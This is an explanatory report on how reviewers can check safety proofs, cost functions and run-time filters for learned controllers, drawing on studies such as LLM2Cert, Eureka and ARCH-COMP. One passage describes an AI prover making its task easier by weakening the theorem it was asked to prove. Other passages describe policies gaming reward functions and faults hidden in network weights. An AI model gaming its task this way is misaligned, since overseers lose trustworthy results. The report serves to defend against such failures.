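Someone who knows what can go wrong has to define the safe set. In the worked example, the unsafe set is a disc, and the theorem permits everything outside it. If an engineer had overlooked a second dangerous region, the proof would be the same. The four obligations also don't require the controller to do anything useful, and a policy that holds a machine still forever can be safe.

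The safety theorem that Cao and colleagues use covers a trajectory only while it stays inside a stated domain. In the worked example the domain is the whole plane, so this restriction has no effect. But suppose the domain for the vessel includes only block temperatures up to 200 °C. If a faulty policy heats the block to 250 °C, the theorem no longer applies to the liquid, even though this is when a guarantee matters most. A reviewer should therefore ask for a proof that the plant never leaves the domain, or for a domain that includes every possible state.

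Software can also prove a slightly different theorem than the reader expects. When proving stability, some tools leave out a small area around the target, where solvers struggle, or replace a cosine with a polynomial approximation. Five earlier methods had certified 19 of 51 systems by their own standards, but only 11 passed when Cao and colleagues rechecked the certificates against the exact conditions. Leaving out a tiny area may be fine for a furnace, where a hundredth of a degree doesn't matter, but the reviewer should make that decision knowingly.

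An AI system asked to prove a theorem can make the task easier by weakening the theorem. LLM2Cert prevents this by fixing the definitions and the theorem in advance, so the model can write only the proof. It also rejects proofs that have gaps or add axioms. Other teams could adopt the same rule by having people approve the theorem statement and preventing the AI system from editing it afterwards.

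The reviewer also has to trust the checkers. Lean's final check relies on a small core program, but in LLM2Cert, solvers settled 253 of the 296 obligations for the 81 solved problems without going through it. A bug in a solver could make it accept a false obligation. Running two different solvers on the same obligation would reduce this risk.

### Neural network policies

A neural network is also a mathematical function, so the same conditions apply to it. But the formula for even a small network is too long for ordinary algebra. The alternatives are to calculate which states the plant can reach under the network's control or to train a certificate alongside the network.

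The first approach is reachability analysis. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the basic procedure. The software starts with a set of possible states, such as a box, and calculates a second set guaranteed to contain every state the plant could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from each new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the plant is safe for every step calculated.

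Each calculated set is usually larger than the true one, and the excess can build up. For example, if a plant's state rotates by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, the true set keeps its size. But if the software encloses the set in an upright box each time, the sides of the box grow by a factor of about 1.4 per step and are 32 times as long after ten steps. The box may then overlap with the unsafe set even though no real trajectory goes near that set. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods for neural controllers often had large errors of this kind.

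Newer tools use more flexible shapes than boxes and split the starting set into smaller pieces. Splitting quickly increases the computation needed, because halving each side of a box gives four pieces with two state variables, 64 with six and over a million with 20. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines this forward calculation with a backward one to reduce the computation. This improved performance, but the number of state variables is still the main obstacle.

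An annual competition gives a good idea of the scale that tool developers now attempt. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe 12 problems in which a neural network controls a plant. Four tools took part. Three of the problems are:

| Plant | State variables | Network | Starting conditions | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Gap of 79–100 m, each car's speed known to within 0.2 m/s | 5 s |
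| Cart steadied by a rotating arm | 4 | 3 hidden layers | Each variable known to within 0.1 | 20 s |
| Simple steered vehicle | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | Position known to within 0.05 in each direction | 10 s |

A proof for the first problem would cover 5 seconds of driving, or 50 commands, because the car's controller acts every 0.1 seconds. This is useful for a single emergency, but an operator would need many such proofs to cover a whole journey. A robot with 20 joints has at least 40 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint.

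A learned certificate can cover unlimited time. Developers train a second network to act as $V$ or $B$, and a verifier searches for states that violate the conditions. They add any such states to the training data and retrain until the verifier proves that none exist.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of nine control tasks that test this final check. The tasks have only two to six state variables because the verifier has to prove the safety conditions for every state within the stated limits. Another problem in the competition uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so verifiers can at least attempt very large networks, but that problem only requires them to check whether small changes to particular images alter the classifier's answer.

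Developers may also replace a plant model to make a proof easier. One of the competition's stability problems concerns a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that moves in two dimensions. The developers replaced its equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, because this made the problem easier for the verifiers. A successful proof therefore applies to this substitute model. Extending it to the drone requires showing how far the substitute can differ from the equations, and how far the equations can differ from the drone.

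Verifiers for neural networks can also have bugs. The competition for these tools deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, and it includes problems with known answers to catch faulty tools. Rounding causes further problems because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round the result of every operation. In earlier years, the organisers allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so two tools could both be marked correct even if one proved a property and the other refuted it. The 2026 rules removed most of this ambiguity, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline result can still depend on how the software performs its calculations.

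Despite these limits, a proof can rule out faults that testing would miss. Theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can hide faults in its weights that no efficient testing will find. A valid proof that a property holds in every state would rule out any hidden fault that violates it. If such a fault exists, the proof attempt will fail or run out of time, and a cautious operator would then reject the network without learning the cause.

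### What every such guarantee depends on

All these proofs have the same form. If the plant stays within the model and the code runs as analysed, then the property holds. In symbols,

$$\left.\begin{aligned} &x(0)\in X_{\text{start}}\\ &\dot x(t)\in F(x(t),u(t))\ \text{ for all } t\\ &u(t)=\pi(x(t))\ \text{ for all } t \end{aligned}\right\}\ \Longrightarrow\ x(t)\notin X_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{ for all } t.$$

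Here $F$ is the set of movements that the model considers possible. It contains a single movement if the model is exact, and more if the model allows for disturbances or uncertain parameters. The proof establishes that the three conditions on the left imply the conclusion on the right. Engineers have to establish those conditions by other means.

The last condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a plant obeys $\dot x = u$ and the policy is $u = -30x$. The function $V = x^2$ falls at a rate of $60x^2$, which proves stability if the command changes continuously. But a computer updates the command at intervals and holds it in between. With 100 updates a second, each update multiplies the error by 0.7, and the plant settles. If the same code runs on an overloaded computer that makes only ten updates a second, each update multiplies the error by −2, and the plant swings further and further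 from its target.

Verification tools can also introduce such gaps. One of the four tools in the 2026 competition for neural controllers analyses every controller as though its commands changed continuously, although the problems specify intervals between commands. A reviewer should therefore compare the timing, sensor errors and delays assumed in the proof with those of the installed hardware.

### Can this work for complex physical systems?

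In 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed guarantees of this form for AI systems in general, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a controller, the world model is the plant model. Controllers should be among the easiest cases, since engineers have been writing equations for machines for centuries.

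Critics object that nobody has a correct model of a complex physical system. Bearings wear, people walk into the workspace, and a robot's foot may land on gravel. A proof about the wrong equations may be worse than no proof if it leads the operator to stop watching. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists open challenges for policies trained by reinforcement learning, including the need for correct and useful abstractions of the learning environment, the size of the networks, and the limited range of properties that verification tools can express.

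The proponents reply that the model can contain a range of possibilities, as $F$ does, instead of an exact prediction, and the proof then covers the whole range. Engineers can also monitor the plant and switch to a simple backup controller when the measurements no longer fit the model. The worked example supports the first part of this reply, since its proof holds for any unknown push smaller than 0.15.

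But a wider range makes the proof harder, and if the range is wide enough, no policy will work across all of it. With the one-line motor controller, a gain of 1.5 works for any motor strength between 0.5 and 1.2. If the strength could be as low as 0.2, the weakest motor needs a gain above 2.5, but the strongest becomes unstable above about 2.1, so no fixed gain works for both. The engineer then has to measure the motor, use a more complicated policy or give up the guarantee.

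Another objection is that proofs will never scale from textbook plants to real ones. The usual answer is that developers only need to find one controller that does the job and has a proof, and they can choose simpler designs to do so. AI systems can search for the controller and the proof together, and checking a finished proof takes comparatively little computation. Cao and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since their system chose its own policies and solved 8 of 14 new problems with five to ten state variables. Those problems are still much simpler than controlling a walking robot, and a company might lose a lot of performance by insisting on designs that it can verify.

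The proponents also don't insist on absolute guarantees, since an upper limit on the probability of harm may be enough. For many plants, no one could honestly offer more. However, the probability depends on the frequency the model assigns to each disturbance, which engineers can learn only from data.

It is already reasonable to ask for a proof when a few measurable quantities determine the behaviour, as with a heating vessel or a single motor. Current results give little reason to expect one soon for a humanoid robot on uneven ground. Better AI will probably help more with finding certificates than with confirming that the plant model is correct, which still requires measurements on the real plant.

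## Can a reviewer predict behaviour from a cost function?

A proof that a heated vessel stays below 90 °C doesn't show how the controller will use the heater within that limit. In a learned controller, this depends largely on the cost function, which may fit on one line. People who read only the cost function often mispredict the behaviour that training will produce. They predict it much better when they can also see how the function scores particular runs of the machine.

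### Why a short formula can have a surprising optimum

Training makes runs with a high return more likely. The return is the discounted sum of a run's rewards,

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t.$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, meaning one complete run of states and commands. (Most of the research uses rewards, so higher totals are better.)

Because only the total reward counts, small rewards can add up to favour behaviour nobody wanted. Suppose a cart starts 30 m from a charging station. It earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer and 50 points for arriving, which ends the run. Driving straight there earns 80 points. But a cart that drives in circles 5 m across earns 5 points per lap, because it gets 5 m closer on one half of the lap and loses nothing for moving away on the other. After 17 laps it has 85 points and can keep earning more. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox,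 Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of circling as a common loophole.

The designer can close the loophole by deducting a point for every metre the cart moves away from the station, so that a lap earns nothing. This is potential-based shaping, in which the designer chooses a function $\Phi$ of the state, such as minus the distance to the station, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Over an unlimited run, all the added terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that added rewards of this form therefore never change how two runs from the same state rank. A reviewer can check whether an added reward has this form without running a simulation.

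Designers often add hints that lack this protection. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on learned driving and found that 13 used hints, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty also discourages a car from moving away from a swerving driver.

A formula without hints can go wrong too. Researchers often study this in Hungry-Thirsty, a simulated grid of 16 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible fed. It is hungry whenever it didn't eat in the previous step, it can't eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with a probability of 10% at each step. The reward function consists of four numbers:

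| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | 1 | 0.95 |
| Hungry | 0.9 | −1 |

These invented values put the four states in a sensible order, with both fed states above both hungry ones. However, if the food is six steps from the water, the best policy under this formula never eats. An agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty averages about 0.73 per step. An agent that goes back and forth spends about ten steps eating, six walking back thirsty and six returning to the food, for an average of roughly 0.4.

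In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave the Hungry-Thirsty task to 30 experts in reinforcement learning, and 53% of them wrote at least one reward function whose best policy differed substantially from what they intended. The experts typically scored each state and action by how good it looked, although the learning algorithm adds up the scores over time.

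### The formula is only part of the design

Most experts design reward functions by trial and error. They train a policy, look at what it does, change the formula and try again. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward function this way.

A reward function can end up fitted to one particular learning algorithm. In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, 68% of the experts wrote a reward function that suited their own algorithm or settings but did worse with others. Booth and colleagues also ran computer experiments that ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the resulting policies performed. The ranking under one algorithm or group of settings correlated little with the ranking under another.

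The discount factor is set outside the cost function, so changing it can change a controller's behaviour while the function a reviewer reads stays the same. The heating network's controller acts every 180 seconds, so heat stored now for use in five hours saves money 100 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a saving of €10 at that point counts as $10 \times 0.99^{100}$, or €3.66. With 0.95, it counts as 6 cents, so training barely rewards storing the heat.

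### Checking how the formula ranks outcomes

A reviewer who can't work out the best policy can still calculate the formula's score for a run that somebody describes. Muslimani and colleagues give an example with a self-driving car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A policy that arrives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4.$$

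This is more than 0, so training would favour a 10% risk of crashing over staying parked. Most people would prefer the opposite.

Muslimani and colleagues measure such disagreements with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of outcomes, and a program ranks the same outcomes by their expected returns. If $P$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $Q$ pairs are reversed, the coefficient is

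$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}.$$

The full formula also handles ties. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The four driving outcomes form six pairs, and only the pair of "parked" and "10% risk" is reversed, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

A single number can't show how serious a disagreement is. Suppose a designer gave a safe trip a return of −1 to account for fuel. Staying parked would then score highest, followed by the safe trip, the risky policy and the crash. Again only one pair is reversed and the coefficient is 0.67, but this car would always stay parked. The reviewer therefore needs to see the reversed pairs as well as the coefficient.

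The same arithmetic gives the crash risk below which driving scores higher than staying parked. With returns of 10, 0 and −50, that risk is one in six. To make the car stay parked at a 10% risk, the designer would have to score a crash below −90.

Knox and colleagues did this calculation for nine published reward functions for driving. Seven scored crashing halfway through a trip higher than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as a rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, so it's unfair to hold it to the standards of a public road.

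One reason to use a mild crash penalty is that the car crashes often early in training, and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A reviewer would then need to know the penalty's final value and how long training continued after reaching it.

### Can people pick the better formula?

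Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to compare pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty and choose the one in each pair that better matched an expert's preferences. The researchers had picked functions that seemed reasonable when judged state by state. In every condition, participants could watch 12 recorded runs and see how the expert had ranked them. In some conditions, they also saw the coefficient for each function, either alone or with a chart comparing the expert's ranking with the function's.

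The researchers trained agents on all the functions. They counted a choice as successful if agents trained on the chosen function learned faster and ended up performing better than those trained on the alternative.

| Information shown | Successful choices | Reported workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Formula and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Formula, coefficient and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

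With only the formula, 55% of the participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. One of them complained that it was hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Extra time didn't solve the problem, because six participants spent longest on the formulas alone and still chose worse. However, three participants got every choice right without help, so some people can read such formulas well.

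The study probably overstates how much the coefficient would help with a real machine. It had only 11 participants, and it used Hungry-Thirsty, a tiny task whose reward function has just four numbers. The "expert" ranking also came from the same performance score that the researchers used to decide which function was better, so the coefficient gave participants part of the answer. On a real plant, someone has to produce the ranking by watching runs or reading logs, and the study didn't count this work.

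A later experiment dealt with some of these limits. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. This time a person, one of the researchers, had supplied the preferences by comparing 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs, with the return their current weights gave each clip. Six participants also saw the coefficient.

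Policies trained with these six participants' weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its true size is very uncertain because the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points. The other group could have worked out the information in the coefficient by going through the 15 pairs, but participants who had the coefficient didn't need to keep track of all 15 each time they changed a weight. Even so, they adjusted their weights 44 times on average, only slightly fewer than the other group's 50.

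### Formulas written by language models

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) automated the trial and error in *Eureka*. Their system gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, and asked for 16 reward functions. It trained a policy on each function that ran, kept the function whose policy did best, and sent it back to GPT-4 with figures on how each term had changed during training. After five rounds, the system's reward functions beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

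An early draft of one published function, for turning an object with a robot hand, apparently added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand would have scored more by keeping its fingers away. A reviewer can spot a wrong sign like this. The revised version uses $e^{-10d}$, which is largest when the distance $d$ is zero. But the final function adds 0.5 times a rotation term and 0.3 times the distance term, then subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for fast spinning, and nobody can tell from these weights whether the hand will learn to turn the object.

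*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares six methods that followed this approach. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed verification, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

"Verification" here meant only that the code worked. The program checked that each function had the right inputs, contained no forbidden commands, ran for one step within a minute and returned finite numbers. A reviewer who sees "verified" next to a cost function should ask what the verification covered.

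The researchers also tried to predict a function's quality before training. In one test, they checked whether the function gave a higher return to an expert's run than to random movements. None of the roughly 600 candidates failed, because almost any plausible function passes this easy test. The function in the driving example also ranks a safe trip above a crash, and its fault appears only in the comparison between staying parked and taking a risk.

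Each function's similarity to the one that came with the benchmark had almost no relation to its performance, with correlations of −0.08 and 0.08 on two groups of tasks. The functions from all the methods were much closer to the benchmark's than random ones were, so this doesn't mean that similarity never matters. But a reviewer can't approve a new cost function just because it resembles one that worked.

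### High scores for the wrong behaviour

A policy may succeed at a task in a way that nobody wants. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simulated humanoid the task of pushing a package to a target while staying in contact with it. With reward functions from Eureka, the robot got the package there by kicking or throwing it. Lee and colleagues split the instruction into subtasks and had an AI model judge each one from video. An AI judge rated the resulting policies as following the instructions more closely than Eureka's, but on some tasks they succeeded less often.

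*A Bird's-Eye View* includes a more worrying example from a simulation of a robot helping a patient. A policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark's reward function, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, about the weight of 300 kg. The reward function did penalise contact force, but gains on other terms can outweigh a penalty, whereas they can't offset a breach of a hard limit.

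Two of the study's authors watched 257 clips and rated how fully each policy had completed its task. They didn't know which method had produced a clip, but they did know the purpose of the study. Their ratings agreed with the benchmark scores much better on some groups of tasks than on others:

| Tasks | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm moving objects (Meta-World) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
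| Simple simulated machines (Gym MuJoCo) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Robot assisting a patient (Assistax) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations have different causes. With the patient, the raters were too generous, because the arm reached a plausible position and the camera often didn't show whether the tool touched the right spot. With the humanoid, the problem was the reward function, which rewarded upright forward movement that the raters didn't recognise as walking.

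The researchers confirmed this by writing two policies by hand, one that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both scored about as well as the best trained policies. Such evidence would suit a debate about a cost function, because the critic's counterexample is a pair of runs in which the worse one has the higher return. The judge can recalculate both returns and needs only ordinary judgement to see which run is worse. If the defender objects that no controller could produce such a run, the critic can submit a controller that does.

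An AI judge wouldn't have removed the need for human reviewers. On poor policies, Claude Opus 5 was about as close to the benchmark scores as the human raters were, but on high-scoring policies its average error was 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. An automated search that relies on such a judge therefore gets its least reliable guidance when its policies start to look good. However, the benchmark scores were sometimes wrong, so a rating that differs from them isn't always a mistake.

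### Designing for one environment at a time

Designing a cost function one environment at a time can make it easier to get right. A household robot has to weigh its distance from people, vases and tables in many rooms, and changing a weight to fix its behaviour in one room may spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward function for each room, and a program then combined them.

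The method treats each cost function as a clue about what the designer wants, an idea from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). Suppose a robot should take a 2 m detour to avoid passing close to a vase in one room, but not a 5 m detour in another. The weight on passing close to the vase must then be equivalent to between 2 m and 5 m of extra travel. A third room without a vase provides no information about this weight, whatever number the designer entered there.

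Let $\tilde\theta_i$ be the weights written for environment $M_i$, and let $\theta$ be the weights that the designer really has in mind. The program calculates

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_1,\dots,\tilde\theta_N) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i).$$

Each factor in the product is large if the path that is best under $\tilde\theta_i$ also scores well under $\theta$. The robot then plans its movements using the average of the likely weights.

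Ratner and colleagues compared two ways of designing rewards, with 30 people working on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm. Each person designed rewards for the same set of environments, both one environment at a time and for all of them together. Designing them separately took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible path.

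The advantage of separate design depended on the number of environments and how many of the relevant features each contained. In further experiments with different sets of grid worlds, the average reduction fell to 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. It made little difference when an environment contained all five, since the designer then had to balance them all at once. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

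The researchers also spared participants a hard part of the job by showing them the path the robot should take. The study did not test reviewing, since participants wrote the reward functions themselves. But a reviewer could divide the work in the same way, checking in each environment whether the best path under the proposed reward function is the right one. The choice of environments matters too. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) found that a nearly empty road exposed a reward function that caused a car to crash.

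### What to show a reviewer beside the formula

A reviewer of the heating network's cost function should first get the settings that determine its effect: the discount factor, the time step between commands, the conditions that end a training run, and the learning algorithm. Designers don't always write these down. Of ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one thoroughly described the reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions that end a run.

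A reviewer can judge the weights more easily when they are expressed as prices. Suppose the cost function adds 2 cents for every hour that the water is 1 K too cold. Leaving the water 10 K too cold for eight hours then costs €1.60, so the best policy will leave it that cold whenever doing so saves more than €1.60 of gas. A heating engineer might see nothing wrong with a coefficient of 0.02 but would object to this behaviour.

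The reviewer also needs a set of example runs, with the formula's return for each. Someone who knows the plant should rank the runs before seeing the returns, and the reviewer should then look at every pair whose order is different when ranked by return. About a dozen runs may be enough for a simple task. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients calculated from 12 runs correlated strongly with those from 1,200. The set should include close calls, risky options and a critic's best attempts to score well while doing the job badly.

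Finally, the developers should train several policies on the formula, preferably with more than one algorithm, and show measurements as well as video. A contact-force plot would have shown the 3 kN force that was hard to see on camera. For the heating network, plots of water temperature and each device's running time would show a generating unit that never switches on.

None of these studies asked reviewers to predict what a policy would do before anyone trained it. Researchers could test this by giving one group of reviewers the formula alone and another the formula with its settings, prices and ranked runs. Both groups would answer specific questions, such as whether the heating controller will leave a generating unit off permanently. The researchers would then train the policy and check the answers.

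## What does a reviewed constraint set guarantee?

Designers use constraints as penalties in training, as limits on average violations, or as hard limits that software enforces at run time. A reviewer who reads "at most 50 N" in a design document can't tell from the number which kind the controller has. The robot arm that pressed on a patient with 3 kN had a penalty for contact force in its reward function, and a hard limit could have worked very differently.

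### Penalties, averages and hard limits

A penalty guarantees nothing about any particular run, because gains elsewhere in the reward can outweigh it. In the steel-rolling study by Siboni and colleagues, the reward function deducts points when a pass through the rolls exceeds the mill's force or torque limit, but nothing forbids such a pass. Over 81 simulated jobs, the best controller scored 60.9 on average and exceeded the limits 13 times, while a simple hand-written controller scored 46.7 and exceeded them 4 times.

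A limit on expected violations gives the controller a budget. Training looks for the policy with the highest return that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d,$$

where $c_t$ measures the violation at step $t$ and $d$ is the budget. Suppose a tank may be too hot for one minute a day on average. A controller can satisfy this by overheating the tank for one minute every day, or for 1,000 minutes in a row once every 1,000 days. The budget may be adequate if the only harm is some wasted energy, but it gives no protection against a single long episode that cracks the tank.

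A hard limit stops a forbidden command before it reaches the plant. How much this guarantees depends on whether the limit applies to the command or to its consequences. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for the cooling plants of two commercial sites. The controller had 59 limits on commands, such as the temperature setting of a chiller, and could guarantee them by never sending a forbidden setting. It could not guarantee another 24 limits this way, because they applied to future sensor readings, which also depend on the weather and on how many people are in the building.

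Luo and colleagues found it very hard to agree on penalty values for these 24 limits and impossible to guarantee them as hard limits. Their system instead used several neural networks to predict the effect of each possible command. It rejected a command if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma > u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is the disagreement among the networks, $\alpha$ sets the caution and $u$ is the limit. The readings then stay within the limits if the predictions are right.

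Correcting commands can still work much better than using penalties. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), one system that corrected a learned controller's commands had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on penalties. The system with correction also began training by imitating existing behaviour, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

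### How a run-time safety filter works

Engineers enforce a limit on consequences by putting a run-time safety filter between the policy and the plant. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides the filter into a backup policy that can keep the plant safe, a monitor that checks each proposed command, and a rule for what to do when a command fails the check.

Take a vehicle that is heading for a wall and can brake at 1 m/s². From 2 m/s, it needs 2 m to stop. The filter checks its commands ten times a second. When the vehicle is 2.1 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, a check goes as follows:

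1. The policy proposes a command, in this case to hold the speed.
2. The filter predicts the state at the next check. The vehicle would be 1.9 m from the wall and would still need 2 m to stop.
3. If the backup could still stop in time from that state, the filter would pass the command unchanged. It would have done so 2.3 m from the wall.
4. Here the backup could not, so the filter either changes the command as little as possible or hands over to the backup. The smallest sufficient change is to brake at about 0.5 m/s². The backup would brake at the full 1 m/s².

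The filter protects the set of states from which the backup can keep the vehicle off the wall indefinitely. This set excludes some states in which the vehicle isn't yet touching the wall. Half a metre away at 2 m/s, for example, no command can prevent the collision, so a filter that checked only for contact would act too late. If the vehicle starts in the set and the filter passes only commands that keep it there, it never leaves. The backup can always supply such a command.

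### Shields, barrier filters and Simplex

A shield is a filter for plants with a limited choice of commands. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate one automatically from a formal specification and a simplified model of the plant's surroundings. The software that stops the heating network from switching off a generating unit within three hours works like a very simple shield. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) notes that the original method guarantees safety and minimal interference only under quite restrictive assumptions. Its version uses a learned model instead and offers a probabilistic guarantee.

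Control barrier function filters suit plants with continuous commands, such as a braking force. They use a barrier function $B$, which is positive inside the protected set and zero at its edge. At each step, the filter solves

$$\min_u \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot B(x,u) \ge -kB(x).$$

Among the commands that don't let $B$ fall too fast, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. The closer the plant gets to the edge, the more slowly $B$ may fall. For the vehicle, $B$ can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. With $k = 5$ per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the filter starts to brake gently 2.4 m from the wall. A filter that switches to the backup only at the last safe check would start braking at about 2.2 m, at full strength.

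The Simplex architecture uses such a switch. An unverified high-performance controller normally runs the plant, and a simple verified controller takes over near the edge of the protected set. Two copies of the same learned controller would be a poor substitute because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, copies share design faults.

Choosing between these methods involves a trade-off. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that optimising filters can make commands chatter, or change rapidly back and forth. Simplex depends on how large a region engineers can certify for the backup. If they can prove only that the backup stops the vehicle from speeds up to 1 m/s, the vehicle has to stay within that limit even if the brakes could handle 2 m/s. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the region by using several backup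 controllers and calculating what each can do under current conditions. In their tests on path-following for mobile robots, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations normally controlled the robot, and the system stayed safe despite deliberately introduced faults.

### What a filter lets the reviewer skip

As with the robot joint's braking program, the argument for the vehicle's safety doesn't depend on where the proposed commands come from. To find out whether the vehicle can hit the wall, a reviewer can examine the filter, the backup and the braking figure, and ignore the policy. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), methods for verifying new types of controller have historically come years or decades after the controllers. A filter lets operators use a new controller before those methods exist.

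The reviewer can't learn anything about performance from the same argument. A policy that always drives at the wall is safe with this filter, but the vehicle will stop in front of the wall and stay there. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that run-time checks for self-driving cars mostly cover things like collisions and road boundaries. A detour can pass all of these checks and leave the car without enough charge to reach its destination. To judge performance, the reviewer still needs the cost function, the policy code if there is any, and test results.

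A reviewer can ignore the policy only if the policy can't interfere with the filter. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a failure in shared memory, power, scheduling or state estimation can disable both. For example, if the policy and the filter use the same distance sensor, one wrong reading can make the policy drive too fast and the filter approve the speed. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which analyses safeguards mathematically, adds that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls. A filter can't stop a person from stepping out 1 m ahead of the vehicle, so engineers have to allow for that beforehand, for instance with a lower speed limit near doorways.

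### A correctly enforced limit that fails

Suppose a reviewer has approved the rule that the vehicle must start braking no less than 2 m from the wall when it travels at 2 m/s. The software enforces the rule perfectly, but the real brakes manage only 0.8 m/s². The vehicle then needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}=\frac{2^2}{2\times 0.8}=2.5\text{ m}$$

and hits the wall.

A delay causes a similar problem. If the brakes take effect a quarter of a second after the measurement, a vehicle at full speed travels another 0.5 m in that time. The table shows what happens when the software commands full braking exactly 2 m from the wall.

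| Real braking | Delay | Distance needed | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | None | 2.0 m | 0 |
| 0.8 m/s² | None | 2.5 m | 0.9 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 0.25 s | 2.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.8 m/s² | 0.25 s | 3.0 m | 1.3 m/s |

In all four cases, the log would show that the software followed the rule. An engineer can correct the rule by using the weakest plausible braking, $b_{\min}$, and the longest plausible delay, $\tau_{\max}$:

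$$\text{distance to the wall} \ge v\,\tau_{\max}+\frac{v^2}{2b_{\min}}.$$

With a delay of 0.25 s and braking of 0.8 m/s², the distance limit at 2 m/s becomes 3 m. The vehicle then has to slow down earlier on every trip, even with perfect brakes, and the rule would still fail on a wet floor that cuts braking to 0.5 m/s². A reviewer therefore has to ask where the two figures came from. Months of smooth driving are weak evidence for the braking figure, because gentle braking doesn't test how hard the vehicle can brake. Someone has to make emergency stops at the highest permitted speed, with the heaviest load and on the worst permitted floor, and measure from the moment the sensor detects the wall.

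### 174 steel-rolling controllers and a stall

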